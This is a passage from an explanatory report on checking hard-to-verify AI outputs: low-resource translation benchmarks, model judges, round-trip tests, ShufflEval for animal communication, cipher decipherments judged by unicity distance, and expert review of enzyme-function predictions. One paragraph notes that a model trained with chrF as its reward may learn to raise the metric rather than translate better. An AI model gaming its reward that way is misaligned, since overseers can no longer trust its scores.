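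People remain the best graders. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common method in which a reader marks each faulty passage, labels the error as one of accuracy or fluency, and rates it major or minor. Separating accuracy from fluency matters because a fluent translation can still get the meaning wrong.

The difficulty is finding qualified reviewers. *XQ-MEval* (2026) was meant to have two for each of nine languages but had only one for Sinhala, Lao and Vietnamese. Vietnamese has tens of millions of speakers, so reviewers can be scarce even for a widely spoken language. Researchers need people who read both languages well, have the time, and did not produce the translations they are judging.

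### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with about 200 speakers, became the standard test of whether AI can learn a language from a book. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a 2022 grammar of Kalamang, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 translated sentences. They also asked a person who did not know Kalamang to learn it from similar materials. The best model scored 45.8 chrF when translating from English into Kalamang, and the person scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, later scored 59.1.

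*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for caution about claiming that AI now learns languages better than people do. The test had only 50 sentences in each translation direction, and they were short and easy. The human learner may have picked up Kalamang from the test itself. Google's team also asked that learner, who was not fluent, to rate both the model's translations and the learner's own.

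Aycock and colleagues then split the book in two. One part contained its example sentences and word pairs with their English translations, and the other contained the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to a smaller Gemini model and tested it on all 100 sentences (chrF++):

| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
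| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book's words but gave the model nearly all the benefit. The whole book outscored the examples by 3.6 points in one translation direction, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to its extra Kalamang words. Across their experiments, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the material.

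This is good evidence that the models were mostly looking up words and imitating examples. It is weaker evidence that they learned no grammar, because chrF++ depends heavily on vocabulary and might barely rise when the grammar improves. Human graders could have settled this, but Aycock and colleagues could not recruit any proficient Kalamang speakers.

### The Kanuri study

In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) chose Kanuri, a language whose speakers they could recruit. About 9.7 million people speak it, mainly in north-eastern Nigeria and neighbouring countries. The researchers scanned a 373-page grammar that had not been digitised, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have read it in training. They also gave the grammar and a dictionary to a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri.

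The linguist translated 102 English sentences. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice, once with the whole grammar and once with only the 2,001 example sentences extracted from it. It had the dictionary both times. Native speakers also translated the sentences, which gave the study the strong baseline that the Kalamang experiments lacked.

In the fluency test, other native speakers saw two unlabelled Kanuri versions of a sentence, one by a native translator, and chose the more natural one. They did not see the English original, so they could not judge accuracy. In the accuracy test, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the back-translation closer to the original.

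| Translator | chrF | Preferred to the native version for fluency | Preferred to the native version for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 with examples only | 19.2 | 8% | 14% |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 6% | 13% |

A translator as good as the native speakers would be preferred 50% of the time. (Shaw and colleagues publish double these percentages, so 100% means a tie, which makes the results look better at a glance.) The differences between the three rows are small enough to be due to chance, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as a linguist with the same books. Saying that it "matches a trained linguist" would be true but very misleading, because both were far worse than native speakers.

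The linguist's poor result also changes how to interpret the finding about grammatical explanations. If a trained person could not use the book to produce good Kanuri, the book may not contain enough information, and the model's failure is weaker evidence about its ability to learn. But this was only one linguist, and another might have done better.

The choice of test sentences also mattered. GPT-4.1 scored 58 chrF on Kalamang but only 27 to 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook, and less on the harder ones above. Scores from different languages are not strictly comparable, but a developer who had tested only Kalamang would have had little warning of the low Kanuri scores. Shaw and colleagues conclude that chrF is a reasonable guide when scores are high but a poor one when they are low, as they are for most low-resource languages.

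### Newer models and disguised languages

*Rashid* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) gets around the shortage of graders by disguising ten well-known languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish. It replaces each letter with another according to a fixed key. To a model, the result looks like a new language. The researchers can then reverse the key and grade the output as ordinary French, using good metrics and fluent readers.

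The researchers gave GPT-5.1 word meanings, three example translations and notes on grammar, but not a whole book. A model judge then listed the errors in each translation and deducted points. Only 11.9% of the translations into English, and about 1% of those into the disguised languages, scored above the worst possible mark. The researchers also read samples in four languages and found the translations unusable in both directions. Yet a program that simply replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent had earned some credit under chrF, though none under the metrics that assess meaning.

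These texts were paragraphs, much harder than Kalamang's short sentences, and changing the letters disrupts some sound patterns that a real language would have. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may also do better, but they are harder to test on Kalamang itself because the grammar has been freely available since 2022 and may be in their training data. Even when a language is considered unseen, some of its words may have been in the training data. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on problems from a linguistics olympiad and could not rule this out.

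Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to make better use of dictionaries, examples and grammar passages. One model's chrF score on Kalamang rose from 26 to 35 although its training included no Kalamang, which suggests that the skill carries over to new languages. However, chrF was also the training reward, so part of the gain could come from learning to raise chrF rather than to translate better. Native readers would have to judge the translations to determine how much they improved.

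### Asking a model for a grade

A developer who has no reference translation and no one to read the output can ask a language model to grade the translation against the source, a form of *reference-free evaluation*. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Struggle*, compared such grades with the average scores of three human raters in eight language pairs. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the translations in the same order.

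The researchers tested models without special training, both with and without a few graded examples in the instructions. For translations from English into five Indian languages, the best correlations ranged from 0.20 for Telugu to 0.36 for Tamil. For translations into English from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. CometKiwi, a network trained specifically to grade translations, had higher correlations, from 0.34 to 0.86. The language models were small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence about today's best judges. The lower correlations for translations into Indian languages are still concerning, because a developer who reads only English most needs help grading translations out of English.

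Even a high correlation would not be enough, because a judge could rank every translation correctly while scoring each one 30 points too high. A developer relying on those scores would release bad translations.

An October 2026 audit shows that a judge's approval can mislead. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used AI to translate safety and mathematics tests into 11 widely spoken languages, including Arabic, Thai and Polish. Software accepted a translation if it was complete and correctly formatted. A language-identification program then found that 274 of the accepted translations, or 1.2%, were still in English.

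A model judge from a different company had rated 99.6% of the translations as preserving the meaning. On one set of short safety questions, 179 of 4,950 translations were still in English, but the judge found fault with only about 15 translations, or 0.3% of the set. If it graded the whole set, as Al Sahili and colleagues' description implies, it must have approved at least 160 untranslated texts. It had been asked only whether the meaning was preserved, and an exact copy of the English does preserve it.

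The translations looked less accurate when the same judge assessed them in a blind test. It labelled each safety prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing any other version, and its label for a translation matched its label for the English original 92.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches were the judge's mistakes, since it mislabelled 11% of the English prompts. Al Sahili and colleagues treat all these results as a way to find suspicious items, and say that bilingual people still need to check the translations.

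### There and back

*Round-trip translation* also requires no reader of the language. One system translates an English sentence into a language such as Hausa, and the same system or another translates it back. A program then compares the two English sentences.

A system can get a perfect result by copying the English unchanged, so the untranslated texts in the October audit would probably have done very well. A system can also succeed by making the same mistake in both directions. If it turns "Planned Parenthood" into the Hausa for "planned parents" and reverses the mistake on the way back, the name returns intact, although a Hausa reader would not have known which organisation it meant. A system with a consistent but wrong dictionary could pass this way on every sentence.

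Translating back with a different system makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out, because both systems may have learned from the same faulty texts. The second system also adds errors of its own. Al Sahili and colleagues used NLLB to translate back and got average chrF++ scores between 56 and 71, which they expect understate the quality of the translations. A fluent second system can also make a translation look better than it is, by guessing a sensible English sentence from garbled input.

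Human translations also lose meaning on a round trip. In the Kanuri study, a native speaker's translation of a sentence about a toad came back as a sentence about a salamander. Shaw and colleagues allowed for this by putting the native-speaker translations through the same process as the others. A round-trip score is much more informative when it can be compared with the score of a translation known to be good.

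### A small study that could work

Küpers has planned a practical benchmark for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of Oshiwambo, which more than a million people speak in Namibia and Angola. Two native speakers are translating 600 English sentences, and both will translate the same 30 to show how much two good translations differ. The benchmark will use chrF++ to score systems on 180 sentences that developers promise not to study in advance.

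Five to ten native speakers per dialect will also rate the translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, once for adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and once for fluency. Labels such as "Translation A" will hide which system produced each translation. The order will be random so that no system benefits from always coming first. Each session will include five to ten translations already known to be good or bad, and Küpers will exclude raters who misjudge too many of them. When two ratings differ by two points or more, an outside academic will review them.

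A test of 50 sentences can detect only large differences between systems. If two systems were equally good and there were no ties, one or the other would win on 33 or more sentences only about 3% of the time, but a 30 to 20 lead could easily happen by chance. Adding raters would make each sentence's score more reliable, but it wouldn't make the 50 sentences more representative of the language.

Small samples can also miss rare failures. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in South-East Asian languages, native speakers reviewed 90 or 91 translations per language. If 1.2% of the translations were still in English, as in the October audit, a random sample of 90 would miss them all about a third of the time. A language-identification program can check every item for this, so the human raters can focus on meaning.

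Küpers's known bad translations should include fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, since even careless raters will spot gibberish. It would also help if raters graded the human translators' versions of all 50 sentences without knowing whose they are. An AI system's average of 3.8 out of 5 is hard to interpret alone, but much easier if the native translators averaged 4.6.

The raters will come from about 40 volunteers who already support Küpers's project, which runs an AI assistant for Namibians. Hiding the systems' names prevents raters from favouring a particular system, but supporters of the project may be generous to AI translations in general. Küpers acknowledges the bias and hopes to add outside academics. Grading the human translations would also help, because a generous rater would probably give both kinds higher grades.

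The ratings are due in early 2027. Küpers has already tried a few prompts on Meta's model Muse Spark and thought its Oshiwambo was noticeably better than other systems', but calls this anecdotal. If Küpers gets access to the model in time, the volunteers will grade its translations without knowing which ones came from it.

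## Can a translation or decipherment be confirmed from the text alone?

Küpers can ask Oshiwambo speakers to grade a translation, but nobody could ask sperm whales to grade a translation of their clicks, which some researchers hope to produce with AI. Biologists can play recorded sounds to animals and watch the response, but this can harm them. For example, sperm whales have broken off feeding dives after hearing killer whale calls.

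A system could invent whale conversations without anyone noticing. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) illustrates the problem with three English versions of one article in Santali, a language of South Asia. One is about a religion, one about a railway line, and one about children and wild animals. All three are plausible, but only one is a real translation, and a reader who knows no Santali cannot tell which.

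### Does the order still make sense?

Paradise and colleagues of the whale research group Project CETI propose a test, *ShufflEval*, that needs only the English output. It relies on most conversations making more sense in their real order than in a random one. The tester divides a recording into segments, such as each whale's turn to "speak", and has the system translate each segment separately. The tester then gives a language model the translated segments in their true order and in a shuffled order, unlabeled, and the model picks the version that reads more naturally. It should usually pick the true order if the system is translating, but only about half the time if the system is making things up.

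The test works only if the system translates the segments separately. A language model that saw the whole recording could invent a dialogue between two whales, with every reply in the right place, and score close to 1 without understanding any of the clicks. A system that sees one segment at a time has no access to what it invented for the others, so nothing would make its inventions fit together in the true order.

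The formula for the loss, where lower is better, is:

loss(*T*) = Σ ρ(*T*, *T*′) / (*k*! − 1)

Here *T* is the translation in its true order and *k* is the number of segments. The sum Σ covers all *k*! − 1 shuffled versions *T*′. The term ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled version and 0 if it prefers the true order. The loss is therefore the share of shuffled versions that the judge prefers to the true order, and the ShufflEval score is 1 minus the loss. For example, three segments have five shuffled orders, so if the judge prefers the true order to four of them, the loss is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

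A high score on one conversation is weak evidence. If the system invented the segments, the true order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the possible orders, so the score will be 0.9 or more about one time in ten. Luck mostly averages out over many conversations, and with 100 of them, a system that invents everything should rarely average more than about 0.56.

### How well the score tracked translation quality

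Paradise and colleagues had no whale translations to test, so they used human languages for which they could also compute a standard reference-based score. They chose ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias and had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 then compared the translated paragraphs in their true order with the same paragraphs shuffled. On real English paragraphs, it had picked the true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. Six paragraphs have 719 shuffled orders, so the researchers sampled ten and had GPT-5 compare each with the true order twice, swapping which came first. For the reference-based score, GPT-4 rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the English version of the article.

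The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages that were meant to be very unlike human ones, and repeated the test with sentences instead of paragraphs. The table shows the correlation between the two scores:

| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual translations | 0.54 | – |
| Average for each model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

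The averages agree better because they smooth out noise from the small number of shuffles and from English articles that were not exact translations of the originals. But the 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Newer models do better at most things, so many measures of ability would have ranked them in a similar order. The 0.54 for individual translations is a better guide for someone deciding whether to trust a single translation, and it is too low for that purpose.

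The invented languages are also an easier test than whale communication. The translating models received a description of each language and its imaginary culture, which nobody has for whales. GPT-5 invented the languages, judged the order and was one of the translators, so the texts may have suited it unusually well.

### What the score can miss

Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect translator can score poorly. They imagine cows that keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?" to one another. Shuffling those calls changes nothing, so even a flawless translation would score about 0.5. A low score could therefore mean either that the translator is bad or that the animals' messages have no meaningful order.

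A poor translator can also pass. If every segment began with a number, a system that translated only the numbers could get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone who read the output would notice this. Consistent mistakes would be harder to spot. In another of their imaginary conversations, a young whale wants to dive and its mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago. If the system always translated "dive" as "sing" and "surfaced" as "fell silent", the conversation would still read best in its true order, so a system with a consistent but wrong dictionary could pass, as it could with a round-trip translation.

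A high average over many conversations is therefore good evidence that some information survived translation, but it doesn't show how much survived or whether the words are right. Paradise and colleagues suggest adding observations such as the animals' locations or feeding patterns. These could expose the mistaken "sing", because the whales would dive soon after a conversation translated as being about singing.

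### How much text is enough?

If researchers collect enough text, wrong translations should eventually give themselves away by producing nonsense. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out how much text this takes in a simplified model. A learner considers a fixed set of possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible. Its error rate is at most proportional to:

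ln(number of possible translators) / (α × number of texts)

Here α is the share of possible texts that make no sense in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Squaring the number of possible translators doubles its logarithm, so the learner needs twice as much text for the same guarantee. Adding recordings stops helping once the collection includes everything the animals say, which is another reason simple calls are harder to decode than a rich language.

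Cryptographers have had a similar rule since the 1940s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced the *unicity distance*, the length of text beyond which only one key should give a sensible message. It depends on how many keys are possible and how predictable the language is. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and choosing one takes 88.4 bits. A letter picked at random carries 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it easier to guess. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the language's *redundancy*. Dividing the two gives:

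unicity distance = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

About one in 2^(3.2*N*) random strings of *N* letters is sensible English, so the expected number of wrong keys that produce sensible English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2*N*). For 20 letters this is about 22 million, although many of those keys would give the same message because they differ only in letters it doesn't contain. For 28 letters it is about 0.4, and for 40 letters about one in 800 billion. A solver who finds a key that turns 40 letters into sensible English can therefore be confident in it without seeing the original message.

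Láng says in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that Shannon's formula settles whether a solution to a classical cipher is arbitrary. This is a little too strong, because the formula is reliable only if the solver has identified the type of cipher, copied the signs correctly and applied the key without exceptions.

### Napoleon's letter

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The best known is an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, about the positions of French and allied troops. Carter Church, an engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scan of the letter and had a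 solution six hours later, without needing to learn much about codebreaking.

The letter has about 1,300 marks and uses 155 different signs, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). It is a homophonic cipher, in which several signs can stand for the same letter. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, specifying a key would take about 729 bits (155 × 4.7). Assuming French is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance is 228 letters, less than a fifth of the message.

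Some signs may stand for whole words, which gives the solver more choices. ARCSI's *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, a partial key from the same year, has spaces for words such as "général" and "vous" as well as signs for letters. (Eugène, Napoleon's stepson, sent the letter to Marmont.) If each sign could stand for any of 1,000 letters, syllables and words, the unicity distance would rise to about 480, still well below 1,300. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church said that the solution was "mechanically testable" and that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent, historically consistent text. The arithmetic supports this for the letter as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee the reading of every sign. Five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once.

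Outside evidence also supported the decipherment. GPT-6 Astra connected the letter with a partial key that a historian had already catalogued. That key supplied 33 letter values that the model had not chosen to fit its reading. Nearby letters helped Church confirm the date. Church also consulted Tomokiyo, who now lists the cipher as solved, and published the transcription, key and scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

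### A prayer hidden in a book

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a much shorter cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher, known as the Cyphral Distich, is two lines of 32 numbers each that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart printed at the end of a 1653 book. The numbers follow 32 short petitions. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) explains that the first number in each line points to a word in the first petition, the second number to a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for "King Charls the Second", and Urquhart was a committed royalist.

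Even 64 letters are plenty here, because the solver has nothing left to choose once the rule is fixed. An AI could try so many rules that one eventually works by accident. This is a reasonable worry, since AI is good at problems that involve lots of searching and testing, as Schneier (2026) remarks in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*. But trying a million rules adds only 20 bits, which about six extra letters would offset. The solution also needs one small exception, which is to count a two-word Latin phrase as one word. Allowing a one-word shift in either direction at any one of the 64 positions adds another 7 bits, or about two letters.

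Fable also solved Urquhart's longer Cyphral Octastich, in which 285 numbers point to words on successive pages of another of his books. This solution is less tidy. In 44 of the 275 readable positions, the right word is one to three places away from the numbered one. From the 159th number on, every number refers to the page before the expected one. The fifth line contains the nine letters "CONERTHTO", which Fable could not read.

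Specifying which 44 positions to adjust, and by how much, takes about 280 bits. That uses up the redundancy of roughly 90 letters, and the page shift uses up about three more. More than 180 letters' worth of evidence remains, so the reading as a whole is still secure.

Readers of the blog Schneier on Security (2026) then checked the work against old copies. One obtained scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and found the same nine unreadable letters in the same place, so they were not a modern typing error. That reader also found support for the page shift, but no missing or repeated page to explain it. In November David Oranchak, who had helped crack one of the Zodiac Killer's ciphers, worked through both solutions and said they appeared correct.

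Oranchak could not find either cipher in an edition from Urquhart's lifetime, although the other reader says copies in Edinburgh and Glasgow contain them. The decipherment can't resolve this disagreement. It is very strong evidence that whoever wrote the numbers worked from Urquhart's books, but that could have been someone other than Urquhart.

A correct decipherment may also show little about how the AI found it. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, describes how GPT-6 Astra broke a German Enigma message from July 1941. The model referred to files from the German federal archives, which hold related messages both in cipher and in plain text. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptology who studied the model's logs, could not tell whether it had reached the archive's digitised collections or found the files elsewhere. Finding the right files is a useful skill,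 but checking whether the model can break Enigma without them requires another test.

### The price of a free choice

One reader of the blog suggested that "CONERTHTO" was "Conerth to", where Conerth is a variant spelling of a family name. This may be right, but the text alone can't confirm it. If a solver can treat any awkward group of letters as an unusual name, those letters no longer count as evidence for the solution.

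Unicity distance can measure the cost of such choices. If the solver has *f* bits of free choice for each letter, the formula becomes roughly:

text needed = bits in the key / (redundancy − *f*)

For a simple substitution cipher in English, which needs 28 letters when the solver has no free choices, the results are:

| What the solver may do | Free choice per letter | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the key exactly | 0 bits | 28 letters |
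| Swap any letter for one fixed alternative | 1 bit | 40 letters |
| Rearrange the letters within five-letter words | 1.4 bits | 49 letters |
| Do both | 2.4 bits | 108 letters |
| Rearrange, and swap any letter for one of three alternatives | 3.4 bits | No amount is enough |

Each choice increases the amount of text needed to confirm a solution by more than the one before it, because less redundancy is left. In the last row, the solver's freedom exceeds the language's redundancy, so wrong keys keep producing sensible text however long the message is.

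This helps to explain why codebreakers rejected an earlier solution to the first half of the Zodiac message. Láng says that half was about 170 characters long and the proposed key had nearly 100 signs. If such a key is applied exactly, confirming the solution takes about 147 letters, so the text was barely long enough. If each letter is allowed one alternative, it takes 214, which is more than the text contained. In 2020 Oranchak and two colleagues solved all 340 characters, other people tested the key, and the FBI confirmed the result.

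Many proposed readings of the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, depend on choices left to the interpreter. In 2016 the computer scientists Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak explored the idea that it was Hebrew with the vowels left out and the letters of each word rearranged. Their program turned the ten words of the opening line into Hebrew. After a few spelling corrections, Google Translate produced a sentence about a woman making recommendations to a priest. Rearranging letters, supplying vowels and correcting spelling all made it easier to get a sensible sentence by chance, and one line is far too short to rule that out. Hauer and Kondrak acknowledged that the result might be a product of rearranging letters. A stronger claim would need the same rules to produce connected sentences on many other pages, with no new corrections.

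Readings in which each sign stands for a whole word are even harder to confirm. Láng discusses the Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript that codebreakers failed to read for many years. If a solver may read each group of signs as any noun, without following a grammar, the method will produce a prayer, a list of demons or a string of obscenities equally well. More text doesn't help if it keeps introducing new signs, because the solver can freely choose a meaning for each one.

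Gábor Tokai and Levente Király avoided this by requiring each sign to keep one meaning unless they could justify an exception. Words they had worked out in one part of the codex then made sense in others. The numbers also matched those in the Gospels, including five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Láng finds the solution convincing but notes that some signs still have several meanings, including one combination that can mean "we", "man" or "you". A reader has to learn much of the proposed language before judging it, so few people can check the claim independently.

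### Controls and outside evidence

An evaluator who cannot count the free choices can try the same method on a text that contains no message. The journalist Michael Drosnin claimed that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew Bible foretold modern assassinations, and said he would take his critics seriously if they could find assassinations in *Moby-Dick*. According to Láng, the mathematician Brendan McKay and colleagues soon found those of Abraham Lincoln, Martin Luther King and John F. Kennedy. An evaluator could check an AI's decipherment in the same way, by scrambling the signs and running the system again. If it still produces a coherent text, its reading of the original is worth very little.

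Some messages are too short for a decipherment to be confirmed from the text alone. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes a coded paragraph in a French ambassador's letter of 1574 that may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov found a letter from 1578 with the decipherment written in the margin and used it to reconstruct the cipher.

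A historical record can also confirm details in a decipherment that the solver could not have arranged. The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* describes a letter that the English diplomat William Perwich sent from the French court in 1670. One cryptographer working alone and a team of three solved it separately, as four scholars had separately translated a cuneiform inscription in 1857. The deciphered letter contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day.

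These methods are less able to confirm that a text has no hidden message. Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about a supposedly coded book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee and his associate Edward Kelley said came from angels. The model concluded that the book was almost entirely nonsense syllables and found that it became more repetitive after a certain date in Dee's diary, as if Kelley, who dictated it, had grown lazy. Breen finds this plausible because Kelley was probably a fraud. But a failed search for a key rules out only the kinds of cipher the model tried, and Láng writes that codebreakers agree nobody can prove a string of numbers is a hoax.

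## Who can check a scientific claim that few people understand?

Anyone with some patience can check the solution to a cipher once somebody publishes the key. Far fewer people can check a claim about what a protein does inside a bacterium, and they may need months in a laboratory. AI systems now produce claims this hard to check by the hundred. Specialists have looked closely at three well-known examples: predictions of what several hundred bacterial proteins do, a robotic laboratory's list of new materials, and an enzyme system that AI agents found in viruses.

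Arguments about such claims often mix up four questions:

| Question | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Is it true? | An experiment that would probably have failed if the claim were false |
| Is it new? | A search of publications and databases, and of what specialists know but have not published |
| Did the AI do it? | Full records of the work, including what people told the system and what it had learned in training |
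| Would it work again? | The results of every attempt, not only the successful one, and results on fresh cases |

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A rediscovered result can be true, but it isn't new, and a system may make a real discovery by luck.

### What do these proteins do?

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biochemists classify them with four-part *Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers*. The first part gives the general type of reaction, and the last usually identifies the exact one. Even in *Escherichia coli*, one of the most studied bacteria, biologists have not fully worked out the function of about 30% of the genes.

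In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) described DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts a protein's EC numbers from its amino acid sequence. They took 22 million enzyme sequences from the protein database UniProt and set aside a random tenth for testing. On the test enzymes, 97% of the EC numbers that the system assigned matched the database, and it found 95% of the EC numbers listed there. A standard program that looks for similar sequences was right slightly more often (98%) but found only 59%.

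The researchers then gave the system 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it predicted functions for 464. They randomly picked three proteins from a shortlist of 179, and each of the three was predicted to be a different class of enzyme. All three carried out the predicted reaction in the test tube.

De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, went through 453 of the predictions one at a time. They had unusually good knowledge for the job, since Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had helped to work out in 2009 what one of the relevant enzymes does. They compared each prediction with UniProt and other databases, the published literature and the known chemistry of *E. coli*:

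| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's description | 27 |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: the same EC number repeated for unsuitable proteins | 126 |
| Wrong: confused with a related protein that has a different job | 42 |
| Wrong: contradicted by other evidence | 77 |

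Of the predictions, 166 (37%) were correct and 245 (54%) were wrong. Most of the correct ones were not new to biologists. UniProt listed exactly the same EC number for 121 of the proteins, and 87% of those entries were already in the version that supplied the training data, so the system could have learned the answers from it. The reviewers could confirm only three of the 290 predictions that neither matched UniProt nor were vaguer than its entries.

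Repetition caused the most errors. For example, the system labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of them resembles a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the system defaults to labels that are frequent in its training data when it can't identify what a protein does.

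Other errors were implausible to anyone who knew the organism. The system identified one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* does not produce. It predicted that another protein, YrhB, catalyzes a reaction that biologists had already traced to an enzyme called QueD. Bacteria that have YrhB but lack the gene for QueD cannot carry out the reaction, so YrhB evidently does not catalyze it.

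### Three passes in the laboratory

The laboratory tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted the result for one of the three proteins, YgfF. They rated the second, YjdM, as uncertain because earlier work suggested that *E. coli* does not carry out the reaction. Genes that work together are often near each other, but in most other bacteria the gene for YjdM is not near the genes for related reactions.

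They rejected the third prediction, for YciO. Kim and colleagues had compared YciO with an enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and found it about 6 to 13 times more active. But *E. coli* has its own enzyme for this reaction, TsaC, which works about 20,000 times faster than YciO at the same concentration. Experiments in living cells had also shown that YciO does not perform TsaC's function. The two proteins probably descend from copies of a single gene, and YciO may have kept a little of the original activity while developing a different function.

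The test-tube result was therefore real, but it did not establish what YciO does in the cell. Enzymes can often catalyse reactions other than the ones they carry out in the cell, so an assay that counts any measurable activity as a pass can confirm a wrong prediction. Three tests were also too few. If 37% of predictions were right and the tests were perfect, three predictions picked at random would all pass about 5% of the time (0.37³), and the lenient assay made three passes more likely than that.

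### Why the 97% score hid the errors

The score on held-out enzymes was high partly because the test resembled the training data. Related species have similar versions of the same enzyme. Kim and colleagues removed redundant sequences, but a random split can still put one species' version in the training set and a closely related species' version in the test set. The system can then score well by matching test enzymes to families in its training data.

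De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that experiments support between less than 0.5% and 15% of the entries in UniProt, the database used as the answer key. Software inferred most of the rest from similar sequences. A match with UniProt therefore often means only that the new system agrees with older software, and both may be wrong.

The test also left out the hardest cases. Every test protein was an enzyme whose EC number had at least 100 examples in the dataset. The unstudied *E. coli* proteins include some that are not enzymes, such as EutK, which helps form the shell of a compartment inside the cell. DeepECtransformer predicted that EutK modifies RNA. A test of only known enzymes could not have exposed the model's tendency to label other proteins as enzymes.

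Despite the review's findings, the system may still be useful. It extended known labels to other proteins, and Kim and colleagues confirmed in the laboratory that it had corrected a mislabelled enzyme from an alga. They also described its predictions as candidates for review and said experiments were needed. The *E. coli* proteins had remained unstudied partly because they are difficult, and some of the 42 uncertain predictions may turn out to be right. But a reader who saw the 97% and the three successful experiments would have expected far more than three confirmed results out of 290.

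The reviewers found one warning sign that can be spotted without a specialist in each protein. They estimated how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. Correct predictions tended to depend on a few positions, often ones known to matter for the enzyme's function. For wrong predictions, no position mattered much, as if the system had barely used the sequence. These were averages over groups of proteins, so they don't show how reliably the method would catch an individual error.

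### Did a robot make 41 new materials?

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) announced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. A model trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then examined each product by X-ray diffraction to decide whether the A-Lab had made its target.

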